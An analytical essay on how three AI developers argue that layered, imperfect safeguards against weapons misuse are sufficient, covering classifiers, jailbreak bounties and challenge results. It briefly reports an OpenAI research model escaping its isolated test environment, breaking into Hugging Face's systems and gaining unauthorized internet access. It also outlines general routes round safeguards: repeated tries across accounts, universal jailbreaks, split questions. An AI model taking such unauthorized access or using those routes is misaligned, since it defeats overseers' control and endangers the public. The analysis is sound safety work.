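# Why AI developers say layered, imperfect safeguards are enough against misuse

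## What the three developers claim and how layered safeguards work

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind develop the AI models behind Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini. Their newest models can help a scientist plan an experiment or a programmer find a security flaw, and the same skills could help someone build a biological weapon or break into a hospital's network. All three companies therefore use safeguards, which are any measures meant to stop people from using a model for harm. Examples include training a model to refuse certain requests and banning users.

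The three companies claim that several imperfect safeguards together can reduce the risk of misuse enough to justify releasing a model. None claims that any single safeguard is reliable, and users keep finding jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards. Using several safeguards so that one may catch what another misses is usually called defence in depth.

The argument is mostly about rare and very large harms. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its rulebook for dangerous capabilities, defines "severe harm" as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or that causes economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons are the standard example. OpenAI puts biological weapons ahead of chemical ones because they could do more damage, and it tracks nuclear weapons less closely,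 since building one also requires fissile material and classified knowledge.

Developers try to limit uplift, meaning how much a model improves someone's ability to cause harm compared with the other tools they have. Repeating a textbook gives very little uplift, while telling a beginner why an experiment keeps failing may give a lot. Testers measure uplift with a helpful-only model, a version without safeguards, because refusals would hide what the model could do for someone who got past them.

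### One request, layer by layer

Suppose a person with some laboratory training and bad intentions asks a chatbot for help with a step in growing a dangerous virus.

The first safeguard is the model's own refusal training. The developer rewards the model during training for turning down harmful requests, so it will normally refuse an openly malicious question. Other questions are harder to handle because a student or a vaccine researcher might also ask them. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) says the company trains its models to answer such questions from the general public with a high-level explanation, leaving out step-by-step instructions and laboratory troubleshooting. Someone with a jailbreak may still get around this training.

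If they do, the request still has to get past the classifiers. A classifier is a separate AI system that reads a model's inputs, outputs or internal signals and blocks or flags harmful ones. Checking both inputs and outputs is useful because a question can look innocent when the answer does not. Anthropic trains its version, Constitutional Classifiers, on synthetic examples it generates from written rules about allowed and forbidden content. Making any classifier more sensitive stops more attacks but also blocks more legitimate questions, such as those from biology students.

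Monitoring after the fact is slower but draws on more evidence, because reviewers can look at a whole series of conversations. A question that seemed harmless alone may look different beside forty others from the same person. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) that OpenAI uses AI agents and human reviewers to search for users engaged in biological or cyber misuse, and can combine evidence from several accounts. By then the model has already answered, so monitoring prevents harm only where the harm takes longer than the investigation. Relying on this is reasonable for a biological weapon, which still requires a good deal of laboratory work after the model answers, but much less reasonable for a cyberattack.

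When reviewers find misuse, the developer can suspend the account, and in egregious cases OpenAI may notify the police. A ban does little if the user can easily open a new account, so OpenAI lists identity checks among its possible safeguards and suggests measuring how many accounts a tester can create before anyone notices.

Legitimate virologists also get only overviews from the public service. The developers address this with vetted access, which gives approved users a more capable or less restricted service. OpenAI runs one such programme for cyber defenders, Daybreak, and another for life scientists, Rosalind, and 日本時事新聞 reports that the company counts both among its protections against attackers. Vetted access can act as a safeguard because it lets a developer keep the public service stricter without losing experts as customers. It depends on the vetting and on approved users not sharing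 their passwords.

### What stacking buys

How much protection does all this add up to? Suppose three layers each miss 10% of attacks. If their failures are independent, so that an attack that has beaten one layer is no more likely than any other to beat the next, the share that gets through all three is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

If instead the layers all fail on the same attacks, the extra two add nothing and 10% of attacks still get through, a hundred times as many as if the layers failed independently. Testing each layer separately would not reveal this, because each would still show a 10% miss rate.

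Real systems probably fall somewhere in between. The chance of beating every layer is the chance of beating the first, multiplied by the chance of beating each later layer *given that the earlier ones have already failed*. If those later chances are 50% instead of 10%, the result is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.5%, twenty-five times the 0.1% for independent layers. Layers are likely to share some weaknesses because the same company usually trains the model and the classifiers, often with similar ideas of what an attack looks like, and wording that confuses one language model may well confuse another. Developers can reduce this overlap by choosing layers with different weaknesses, such as an identity check, which works equally well however clever the prompt is.

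*STACK* (2025), by Ian McKenzie and colleagues, gives experimental evidence that attackers can defeat a combination of such layers even when it looks strong against ordinary attacks.

An attacker can also get past layered safeguards by trying many times. If each try has a 0.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* independent tries is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, or about 63% for 1,000 tries. An attacker with a simple script and an unmonitored account could make that many tries without much effort, so a stack that stops 99.9% of attacks gives little protection if nobody is counting the attempts.

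If the developer detects repeated attempts and closes the account after 20 tries, the attacker's chance of success drops to about 2%. If the attacker can open fifty accounts, it goes back up to 63%. And if the layers overlap, so that each try has a 2.5% chance, 20 tries on one account give the attacker about a 40% chance. A weakness in the bans, the identity checks or the independence of the layers therefore makes the other two less useful.

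The formula also overstates how well the defender is protected, because real tries are not independent. Attackers learn from their failures, and a jailbreak that has worked once will usually work again until somebody patches it. A universal jailbreak works for most harmful questions in a domain, such as biological weapons, while a narrow one (Anthropic says "non-universal") works only for particular requests. Suppose an attacker needs ten forbidden answers and each try has a 0.1% chance of success. Finding a new narrow jailbreak for each answer would take 10,000 tries on average. Finding a universal one would take about 1,000 tries, and the attacker would then need only nine more questions. The numbers are only illustrative, but this difference is why developers worry much more about universal jailbreaks.

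### OpenAI: from "near perfection" to "sufficiently minimise"

OpenAI published its biology post in June 2025, when it expected its upcoming models to reach the level it calls "High". A model at that level can meaningfully help a novice with only basic technical training create a known biological or chemical threat. The company wrote that it would not be acceptable to wait for a biological attack before deciding how strong the safeguards should be. Its plan included most of the layers above: refusal training, detection systems that run constantly on every product with a frontier model, human review, and account suspensions.

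It also included end-to-end red-teaming, in which testers attack a system with permission to find its weaknesses and must get through every safeguard, as a real adversary would. Given the arithmetic above, this matters because only an attack on the full stack measures how often the layers fail together. Such tests are hard to do well in biology. OpenAI pointed out that most expert jailbreakers cannot judge whether the answer they extracted is dangerous, while most biologists have no experience of breaking models, so the company pairs them up for the most sophisticated tests.

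In Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent*, Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the company's systems for detecting and preventing harmful use needed something like "near perfection", and that neither 99% nor even "one in 100,000" performance would do. This standard is less extreme than it sounds. If "one in 100,000" is a miss rate, an attacker would still have about a 1% chance of getting through in 1,000 independent tries. The standard also assumes that automated systems will miss some harmful use, which Heidecke said human reviewers must find quickly and act on before any harm follows.

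The written test is softer. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may release a High model only once its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The company has to list the plausible known ways a malicious user could cause that harm, and then answer each of them with at least one of three claims:

- **Robustness:** users cannot get the dangerous help out of the model, because it refuses and resists jailbreaks.
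- **Usage monitoring:** if the model does help, people and automated monitors stop the user before the misuse reaches an unacceptable scale.
- **Trust-based access:** the people who have access will not use the model in that way.

OpenAI's test requires only one claim per route, so the company could in principle pass it with a single very good safeguard on each route, despite the emphasis on layers.

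OpenAI suggests sensible evidence for these claims: how much effort red-teamers needed to succeed, the results of bug bounties (programmes that pay outsiders for reporting weaknesses), and how long it takes to patch a known jailbreak. The company says it will set an effectiveness threshold for each safeguard, but the framework contains no figures. Much of the suggested evidence also concerns one safeguard at a time, so it cannot distinguish a stack of safeguards that fails 0.1% of the time from one that fails 10% of the time.

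An internal Safety Advisory Group at OpenAI reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, then makes a judgement and accepts any remaining risk, but the board can reverse the decision. If another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, provided that it says so publicly, overall risk does not meaningfully rise, and its protections stay stronger than the competitor's.

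In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach. By August it was rewriting the framework, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. In July, an OpenAI research model had escaped its isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A new model, Astra, was also approaching "Critical", the framework's top level for cyberattack ability, at which the 2025 version required OpenAI to halt development until it had specified good enough safeguards. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached that level and needed stronger protection.

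OpenAI published its latest account, *Managing frontier AI risk*, on 18 November 2026. 日本時事新聞 describes four layers in it: the model's own alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend), isolation from files and networks, safeguards that block dangerous requests or actions, and monitoring with a human response. If one layer fails, another should prevent the damage, limit it, or at least alert someone in time to intervene. As a model moves from research to public release, OpenAI relies less on isolation and monitoring and more on alignment, classifiers and later investigation of suspicious users. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each step towards release, and outsiders test the misuse protections of the most capable models.

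Much of that post concerns models that misbehave on their own, but one episode in it is a good test of layered safeguards. On 20 September, isolation failed and a research model got limited internet access that it should not have had. Monitors caught the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began looking at it three minutes later. Stopping the work took two and a half hours. The later layer caught what the earlier one missed, as defence in depth intends, and most of the delay came after a human got involved. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added two more barriers, independent of each other. It has also built a system that cuts off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

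Constantin put the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI also admits that stricter demands for evidence slow its releases. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards.

### Google DeepMind: acceptable remaining risk

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now in version 3.1, covers Google DeepMind's models. Google asks how much risk remains once the safeguards are in place, and whether it is acceptable.

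Google first assesses what a model could do without safeguards. It defines a Critical Capability Level for each kind of misuse. A model reaches the level for CBRN weapons if it could give people with low to medium resources enough uplift to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". Version 3.1 of the framework adds a lower level, the Tracked Capability Level, for attacks that would be significant but not severe. Under the framework, Google can release a model below both levels without further justification. For a model at either level, Google builds a set of safeguards, tests them, and estimates the remaining risk. It may release the model externally only after an internal governance body has judged that risk acceptable.

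Google must judge the remaining risk at both the Tracked and Critical levels, but it must add a safety case only at the Critical level, which covers the most dangerous models. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable.

Google suggests that tests might show that a model's refusal rate and its resistance to jailbreaks "together imply" that attackers are unlikely to get around the safeguards. This is a layered argument, and it needs the same evidence about joint failure as OpenAI's does. Google also considers factors other than the strength of the safeguards. In its view, a model needs less protection if its release is small and private, if few people have attempted misuse in its field, or if a rival's equally capable model is already public with weaker protection. The last factor resembles OpenAI's escape clause, but Google doesn't promise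 to stay ahead of the competitor.

Google acknowledges that all this involves "some level of subjective analysis", and says that safeguards should be proportionate, "balancing safety with innovation". It does not put a number on acceptable risk. Readers can learn from the framework what Google will consider, but have no way to predict its decision on a given model.

### Three different promises

Anthropic first applied its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It argues that they are sufficient if they put enough obstacles in an attacker's way to make serious misuse hard, slow and likely to be noticed, even if some jailbreaks succeed.

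The three companies use much the same safeguards, but they promise different things, so what would count as breaking the promise also differs. Anthropic promises obstacles, which outsiders can partly check by attacking the system and recording how long it takes them. Heidecke's "near perfection" would be the most demanding of the three standards if OpenAI had adopted it as a rule, but its actual rule, "sufficiently minimize", is much closer to Google's. Acceptable remaining risk probably most honestly describes what any of them can deliver, but it is also the hardest standard to hold a company to, because the company decides what is acceptable.

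Suppose a researcher reports a narrow jailbreak that extracts one dangerous answer. The safeguards may still meet Anthropic's standard, provided the next answer takes as much effort to extract as the first. Under Heidecke's standard, the automated systems have failed, and human reviewers must catch the user in time. Google would have reason to reassess its estimate of the remaining risk, which might or might not change.

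## Anthropic's 2025 case for its ASL-3 safeguards

Anthropic made its fullest argument for layered, imperfect safeguards in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm unless safety measures kept the risk acceptable. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, a model crossed the threshold for ASL-3 safeguards if it could "significantly assist" people with a basic education in science or engineering in obtaining, producing or deploying them.

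Anthropic did not know whether Opus 4 had crossed that threshold. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the model did clearly better than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on tasks that stand in for weapons work, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from anything they had tested before. In one trial, participants spent two days drafting a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25%, while those who also had a helpful-only Opus 4 scored 63%, plus or minus 13 points. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report put the ASL-3 threshold for this trial at 2.8 times the internet-only score, which works out to 70%. The Opus 4 group fell 7 points short, which is within the margin of error.

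Anthropic therefore applied ASL-3 as a precaution, and kept the option of removing it if further tests showed the model did not need it. The main addition was Constitutional Classifiers. At first they covered only biological weapons, which Anthropic prioritized because of the potential consequences. ASL-3 also added more than 100 security controls, mainly to stop thieves from copying the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anthropic said at the time that the new measures were not meant to stop narrow jailbreaks or to hide single facts that anyone can easily look up.

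### What an attacker would need

Anthropic's argument in its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) begins with how hard it is to make a biological weapon. Anthropic expects a non-expert to take weeks or months, because the work demands skill, often fails and tends to have at least one step where people get stuck. Such a person would need help throughout and would have dozens of questions.

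Anthropic reached this view by consulting biosecurity specialists, including staff of the consultancy Deloitte and the non-profit SecureBio. It keeps the detailed scenarios secret to avoid giving anyone ideas for misuse. This is sensible, but it prevents outsiders from checking the premise on which the rest of the argument depends.

If the premise is right, the attacker needs a universal jailbreak that also keeps the answers accurate and detailed, since a novice would struggle to spot a mistake. Anthropic calls this a "highly effective universal jailbreak" and treats both universality and effectiveness as matters of degree. The company then has to show only that attackers will rarely have such a jailbreak. It argues that these jailbreaks are hard to find, that it will notice them, and that it can fix the weakness quickly.

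### Finding, noticing and repairing

Anthropic's evidence that universal jailbreaks are hard to find comes from human testers, including participants in a public challenge against earlier classifiers, and from automated tests. In one test, Anthropic applied known jailbreak techniques to 25 harmful biology questions, producing about 10,000 prompts. The system blocked 99.7% of them, either at the prompt or at the answer. In another, Anthropic replayed attacks that had worked in earlier bounty testing. The new classifiers blocked 98.3% of these, compared with 93.1% for an older version. Both results are good, but they measure resistance only to known attacks.

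Anthropic pays people to report new universal jailbreaks. Its bug bounty offered between $1,500 and $26,000 for each one, with more money for higher quality and wider coverage. Anthropic calculated that if a skilled red-teamer needs about 50 hours to find a good one, the top payment comes to $520 an hour. The aim is to make reporting a jailbreak more attractive than selling it or posting it online, so the company planned to watch for black-market prices higher than its own. By February 2026 it had raised the maximum to $45,000, or $900 an hour for the same 50 hours. A bounty won't tempt someone who wants a weapon, so it protects against that person only if a bounty hunter finds the same weakness first.

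Anthropic also pays threat intelligence companies to search public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and for stolen login keys of customers it has exempted from the classifiers. In 2025 it planned to add offline monitoring, running slower, more powerful classifiers over past conversations, which it called "an important backstop". In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it had "de-emphasized" this measure because the results were not actionable enough. The change weakens the case more than the brief mention suggests, because bounties and forum searches depend on somebody talking about a jailbreak, whereas offline monitoring could also catch an attacker who told nobody.

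To support its claim about quick repair, Anthropic split about 16,000 prompts from earlier red-teaming into two halves by date. It had language models write many variations on the attacks in the earlier half, trained a new classifier on those variations, and tested it on the later half. The attackers' success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%. Building the classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took another hour or two, though putting it into service could take days.

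Splitting the prompts by date was a good choice because it imitates the real problem of using past attacks to stop future ones. But both halves came from the same red-teaming, so the later attacks probably resembled the earlier ones. Anthropic acknowledges that the method works less well against unfamiliar attacks, and allowed itself weeks or months to respond to any that exposed a fundamental weakness.

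The single round of repairs also raised the share of harmless questions that the classifier wrongly blocked, from 17.9% to 21.5% on a set of graduate-level biology questions. Most customers never ask anything so advanced, but biologists do. Anthropic thought that training on more examples of harmless biology would probably solve the problem.

In practice, Anthropic has fixed jailbreaks more slowly than the experiment implied. By February 2026, it had fixed all but the most recent of those reported by bounty hunters and outside red-teamers, but it admitted that they "took longer to remediate than we had hoped".

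### Who decides what counts as robust?

The policy in force in 2025 required Anthropic to be "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" a dangerous capability. Anthropic took this to mean that it had to identify the most likely ways AI could help someone get and use a CBRN weapon, and put "significant obstacles" in the way. It set no numerical target because there are no real-world statistics to calculate the risk from. It also pointed out that almost anyone could find and use a universal jailbreak when it first made the commitment, and that the standard was meant to end that.

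Anthropic rejected stricter readings of the standard, under which safeguards would have to protect against every path to harm, however unlikely, or work 100% of the time. It did so partly because the same policy calls for monitoring and rapid repair, which would be pointless if the safeguards never failed. It also cited the policy's statement that managing risk should be "proportional" and "iterative". It argued that the burdens of extremely restrictive measures could far outweigh their benefits, and that such measures could draw effort away from other safety work.

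The obvious objection is that Anthropic wrote the standard, chose how to interpret it and announced that it had passed. Proportionality is a good answer to people who demand perfect safeguards, since no developer could meet that demand and still release a useful model, but it is a much weaker answer to people who only want a stricter test than "significant obstacles".

Anthropic's own policy required red-teaming to show that realistic attackers were "highly unlikely" to be able to "consistently" extract information that would greatly increase their ability to cause a catastrophe. The word "consistently" supports Anthropic's focus on universal jailbreaks. But "highly unlikely" requires more than making extraction difficult. A safeguard that stops 99 of every 100 serious attackers is a significant obstacle to each of them, but if 200 try, about two get through.

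### One day in five to ten

Anthropic offered one number that outsiders can examine. It expected a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak to be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. This was a forecast, not a limit, but Anthropic said it would "consider costly remediations" if such jailbreaks turned out to be far more common.

Under the forecast, an attacker could use a public jailbreak on 6 to 12 days of a 60-day project. Someone with fifty questions ready could probably ask them all in an afternoon. The estimate is therefore reassuring only if the attacker can't prepare the questions in advance, or if the jailbreak makes the answers worse.

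First, suppose the project requires ten rounds of advice, and each new problem appears only after more laboratory work. If a jailbreak is available on a random one day in ten, the attacker waits about ten days for each round, or 100 days in total. At one day in five, the total is about 50 days, which still fits within the 60 days. Across Anthropic's range, the delay therefore varies from serious to almost none. In practice, the days when a jailbreak works would probably come in runs, because a jailbreak keeps working until somebody fixes it. A run of six days would suit an attacker who wants a complete plan, but would be less useful to one who needs help with an experiment two months later.

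A jailbreak that weakened the model's answers would leave some protection in place. Anthropic reported that most jailbreaks it had seen made the model less capable, and that in one small trial a jailbroken model helped novices no more than internet search did. The company warned against assuming the same of every jailbreak.

So far the forecast looks too pessimistic, if anything. In February 2026, Anthropic said it knew of no public universal jailbreak since the launch in May 2025. Its threat intelligence contractors had found none in private spaces either, though Anthropic conceded that they might not have got into the right ones.

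A fault in Anthropic's own systems was a bigger problem. The 2025 case assumed that the classifiers would nearly always be running. Anthropic wrote that an outage would be worse than a public universal jailbreak, and that it expected outages to be rare. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes an outage that had already begun by then. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers did not run on the platforms contractors use to give feedback on Claude. About 50,000 people had access, and many of the vendors that hired them did not screen them adequately.

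The setting that switched off the blocking also switched off the logging, so a single mistake removed two layers. Anthropic later searched the transcripts and found no clearly concerning misuse. It still raised its assessment of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low", and said other undiscovered faults now seemed more likely.

### Less likely routes and short conversations

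Anthropic also considered six routes that do not involve a public jailbreak and judged each unlikely. An attacker might find a universal jailbreak privately, but bounty hunters and hobbyists would probably find it too. An attacker might buy one on the black market, but the seller would need to have kept it from everyone likely to report it. An attacker might also pose as a trusted customer or steal a trusted customer's key, which Anthropic tries to prevent by vetting those customers and monitoring their use.

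Two more routes involve stolen weights. The attacker could steal them directly or use an unprotected copy that another thief had released. To counter these, Anthropic relies on its security controls and on being able to shut down a public copy. The last route is to ask a series of innocent-looking questions whose answers add up to something dangerous. Anthropic says it designed its classifiers to block that too.

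Some of these routes seemed more likely by February 2026. Anthropic now called a privately found jailbreak "plausible" and the abuse of a trusted account "not implausible". A single life sciences company could use up to 10,000 exemptions from the classifiers, and Anthropic expected to grant more over time. Judging the routes one at a time also understates the total risk. If each of the six had a 2% chance of working, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would work would be 1 − 0.98⁶, or about 11%.

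Anthropic also acknowledges that a novice might get a detailed plan out of the model in one short session and then carry it out without further help. The company "provisionally excluded" such threats from its main analysis because it thinks anyone with months to spend would gain far more from continuing advice. It believes the classifiers reduce this risk too, but is less confident about how much, and it said the same in February 2026.

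The main argument that ASL-3 works leaves out short periods of help, and this is probably the weakest part of the case. The trial that brought Opus 4 close to the threshold gave participants only two days with the model, and they more than doubled the internet-only score. A good written plan is much less than a working weapon, and every participant ran into critical failures. But if two days of help provided enough evidence to justify switching on ASL-3, it is odd that the main argument excludes help that short.

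### How the standard reads now

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 2026, rewords the standard to say that a developer should make a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using its models or stealing their weights. The argument will probably need to show that the safeguards are hard to "reliably, sustainably circumvent" by jailbreaking. This is close to the interpretation Anthropic had to defend in 2025, and a jailbreak that works for only a few days would not obviously breach it.

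The new wording is also a recommendation to the whole industry. Anthropic expects to meet it but says it cannot guarantee this, because attackers keep adapting. It does promise to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, including classifiers at least as robust as the first ones. The list of protections does not include offline monitoring, which was the backstop in 2025.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research group GovAI, points out that earlier versions of the policy committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. Version 3.4 commits it to delay only for its most capable models, and only in certain competitive situations, such as when it has a clear lead.

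Anthropic still uses the phrase "robust to persistent attempts" in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals. In the October 2026 version, it says it hopes and expects to remain robust to such attempts at misuse. It promises to keep its protections as rigorous as they are today, but says it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness" against future attackers.

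## What the jailbreak challenge and bug bounties showed

The main evidence for Anthropic's claim that universal jailbreaks are hard to find comes from people it invited to look for them. It has run several such programmes, which tested different classifiers with different questions, so their results are easy to mix up.

### The private bounty on a prototype

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the first programme. Anthropic received 800 applications through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, and invited 405 people, from university professors to motivated newcomers. About 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times. Over two months, they tried to make Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, for rewards of up to $15,000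 per report.

Anthropic usually gives a cautious figure of "over 3,000 hours" for the participants' effort. The researchers' central estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. They calibrated this estimate on participants' self-reported hours, so it may be too high.

An automated grader passed an answer if it scored at least half as high for detail as a helpful-only model's answers. None of the 113 reports passed on all ten questions, though nine passed on more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as the helpful-only model gave, no report passed on more than five questions, and no participant passed on more than six across all their reports.

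Anthropic concluded that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. That is true if a universal jailbreak must answer every question or match the helpful-only model's detail. Nine jailbreaks would count under a looser definition that requires answers to most questions with at least half that detail. The researchers say the best reports mostly exploited weaknesses in the grading, so the answers were less useful than their scores suggest. That is plausible, but it would also mean the scores are only a rough measure of danger.

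One reported jailbreak looked like a complete success until the researchers traced it to a software fault, which let the model keep writing for up to 128 tokens (short pieces of text) after a classifier had flagged the answer. They didn't count it because the classifier had worked, although an attacker would still have received the text.

The prototype's much bigger problem was that it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website. The bounty therefore showed that strong resistance to jailbreaks was possible at a refusal rate no developer would accept, but it showed little about a product people could use.

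The researchers also used a sample of the participants' prompts to measure how the layers worked together. The attacks succeeded 16% of the time against a helpful-only model and 14% against one with refusal training. Adding a classifier on inputs cut this to 2%, and adding another on outputs cut it to 0.5%. The output classifier missed a quarter of the attacks that got past the earlier layers. Refusal training did little here, but participants had written these prompts to get past it, so it probably does more against ordinary requests.

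### The automated test of an improved version

Anthropic then built cheaper classifiers that raised fewer false alarms, and tested them with 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts about chemical weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the jailbreak success rate fell from 86% without classifiers to 4.4% with them. Refusals of ordinary conversations rose by 0.38 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance in a sample of 5,000, though the rise was more noticeable on chemistry questions. Computing costs rose by 23.7%.

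The 4.4% is the share of attacks on a fixed list that worked. Someone who picked attacks from the list at random would have about an even chance of at least one success after 16 independent tries. No single method on the list got the model to answer all ten questions, which is more reassuring than the 4.4%, but a person could adapt their attacks, which a fixed list does not test.

### The public challenge

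From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by classifiers. Participants had to get the model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons, one per level, in order. They had more than 300,000 exchanges with it and spent about 3,700 hours in total. On the third day, Anthropic added prizes of $10,000 for the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

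Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, although VentureBeat reported that a fault in the interface let some people advance without jailbreaking anything. Four participants, one of them a team of two, passed them all in the last two days. According to The Decoder (2025), Jan Leike, a researcher at Anthropic, said on 9 February that somebody had passed every level but that a universal jailbreak had "yet to be found".

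Anthropic decided that one of the four winners had used a universal jailbreak. It considered another winner's jailbreak borderline, partly because the participant had to adapt it substantially for some questions. The other two winners used several separate jailbreaks, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. Anthropic paid the winners a total of $55,000.

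The number of participants is unclear. Anthropic wrote in its results that 339 people attempted the challenge, and HackerOne gives the same figure. But a chart caption in those results and Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards report both give 339 as the number who passed the first question. The share of participants who passed every level is about 1.2% if 339 is the total, and lower if 339 counts only those who passed the first question.

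The Decoder emphasised that the defences fell within six days, while Anthropic emphasised that each winner needed at least an estimated 33 hours, and 50 on average. Both are accurate. The six days matter more if people publish the jailbreaks they find, because everyone else can then use them. For someone working alone, the hours matter more, but 50 hours is not long for a person prepared to spend months on a weapon. Skill was probably the bigger obstacle, since hundreds of people tried and only four succeeded.

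The 50-hour average also includes only people who finished within the week. Anyone who needed 200 hours could not have finished, so a typical skilled attacker would probably take longer. Dividing all 3,700 hours by the four successes gives 925 hours per full pass, which is closer to the total time a crowd needs, though some participants were probably just curious.

Anthropic made the attackers' job easier by using an automated grader to show them whether each answer was detailed enough. A real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. On the sixth question, participants needed at least 40 rounds of this feedback. The grader sometimes returned a refusal instead of a grade, but Anthropic calculated that rerunning it would have changed the result for only 0.26% of submissions.

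Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged throughout, so the challenge tested them without the monitoring and repair that are supposed to back them up.

Other differences suggest that the result overstates how well the deployed classifiers resist jailbreaks. Anthropic warned that the classifiers it deployed in May 2025 might be less robust than the ones in the challenge, because they were smaller and tuned to raise fewer false alarms. They also guarded against biological weapons, and some questions are much easier to jailbreak than others. The 50-hour figure is therefore evidence about the general method, but only a rough guide to the product Anthropic released three months later.

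### Should only universal jailbreaks count?

Simon Willison (2025) wrote on his software blog, in *Constitutional Classifiers*, that he was disappointed Anthropic had asked for a single universal jailbreak, because one that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps.

The results give him some support. In the private bounty, more than 30 reports contained a passing answer to the easiest question, and four contained one to the hardest. In the public challenge, 339 people got past the classifiers at least once, if the ASL-3 report is right. But the first question was fairly mild, since it was about how to handle a nerve agent safely, not how to make one.

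Anthropic's reply depends on its ASL-3 argument that a novice needs dozens of answers. Sharma and colleagues illustrated this with a simple model of a project with many steps, in which an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step and otherwise gets partial information. They took the 60% from their most successful participant. The attacker then has a 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%, chance of getting detailed answers at every step of a ten-step project, and about a 0.004% chance for a twenty-step project.

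The researchers call the model illustrative, and it probably overstates how well the safeguards work. It assumes the steps are independent and equally hard, but a real attacker could retry a failed question, combine jailbreaks, or find some answers in a textbook. Someone who already understands most of the process may need only one answer, and a test that counts only universal jailbreaks would miss that person.

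The two winners whose jailbreaks were not universal also ended up with all eight answers, so either kind of jailbreak would serve an attacker who needed only those eight. A universal jailbreak would matter to an attacker with more questions, though even it may not make the next one easy to answer. Anthropic found that participants who already had seven answers spent at least three more hours on the last one. At that rate, fifty further questions would take 150 hours.

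Anthropic has since acknowledged that there is "no agreed-upon framework" for describing how severe a jailbreak is. Until there is one, a count of universal jailbreaks is more useful when reported with the number of questions each partial jailbreak got the model to answer.

### How much help does a jailbroken model give?

An answer that gets past the classifiers may still be poor. In the public challenge, passing answers to seven of the eight questions scored 59% to 75% of the helpful-only model's average for detail, while those to the other question scored slightly higher than that model. Participants moved on as soon as they passed, so a patient attacker could probably have got more detail.

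Anthropic tested the usefulness of jailbroken answers more directly in a trial with 24 novices, who had backgrounds in science or engineering but no experience of biology. They had up to 16 hours to write a detailed plan for acquiring an infectious virus. Anthropic split them into three groups of eight:

- one with only internet search
- one with a helpful-only model
- one with a safeguarded model and a tool that applied a jailbreak written by an expert.

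People with extensive biosecurity experience then marked the plans against a prepared list. The group with the jailbroken model did no better than the internet group, while the helpful-only group did significantly better than both. Technical problems had delayed the jailbreak group, so Anthropic gave it three days instead of two. Staff also helped anyone who reported errors with the tool. The extra day makes it less likely that the group did badly for lack of time.

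With groups of eight, the finding that the helpful-only group did better is much stronger than the finding that the other two were equal. A comparison this small can detect a large difference, as it did for the helpful-only group. But if the jailbroken model had raised scores by one standard deviation (as much as a typical participant differs from the group's average), a standard test would have missed the improvement about half the time. The trial shows that this jailbreak destroyed much of the model's usefulness to novices, but it doesn't rule out that some remained.

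It also tested only one jailbreak, and others may impair the model less. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested two others on Claude Opus 4, using difficult multiple-choice science questions. The model's score fell from 74% to 32% with one and to 49% with the other. Guessing among four options would score 25%, so the first left the model barely better than chance, while the second preserved about half of the model's advantage over guessing. The researchers expect attackers to find jailbreaks that preserve more of it.

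### Later bounties and Constitutional Classifiers++

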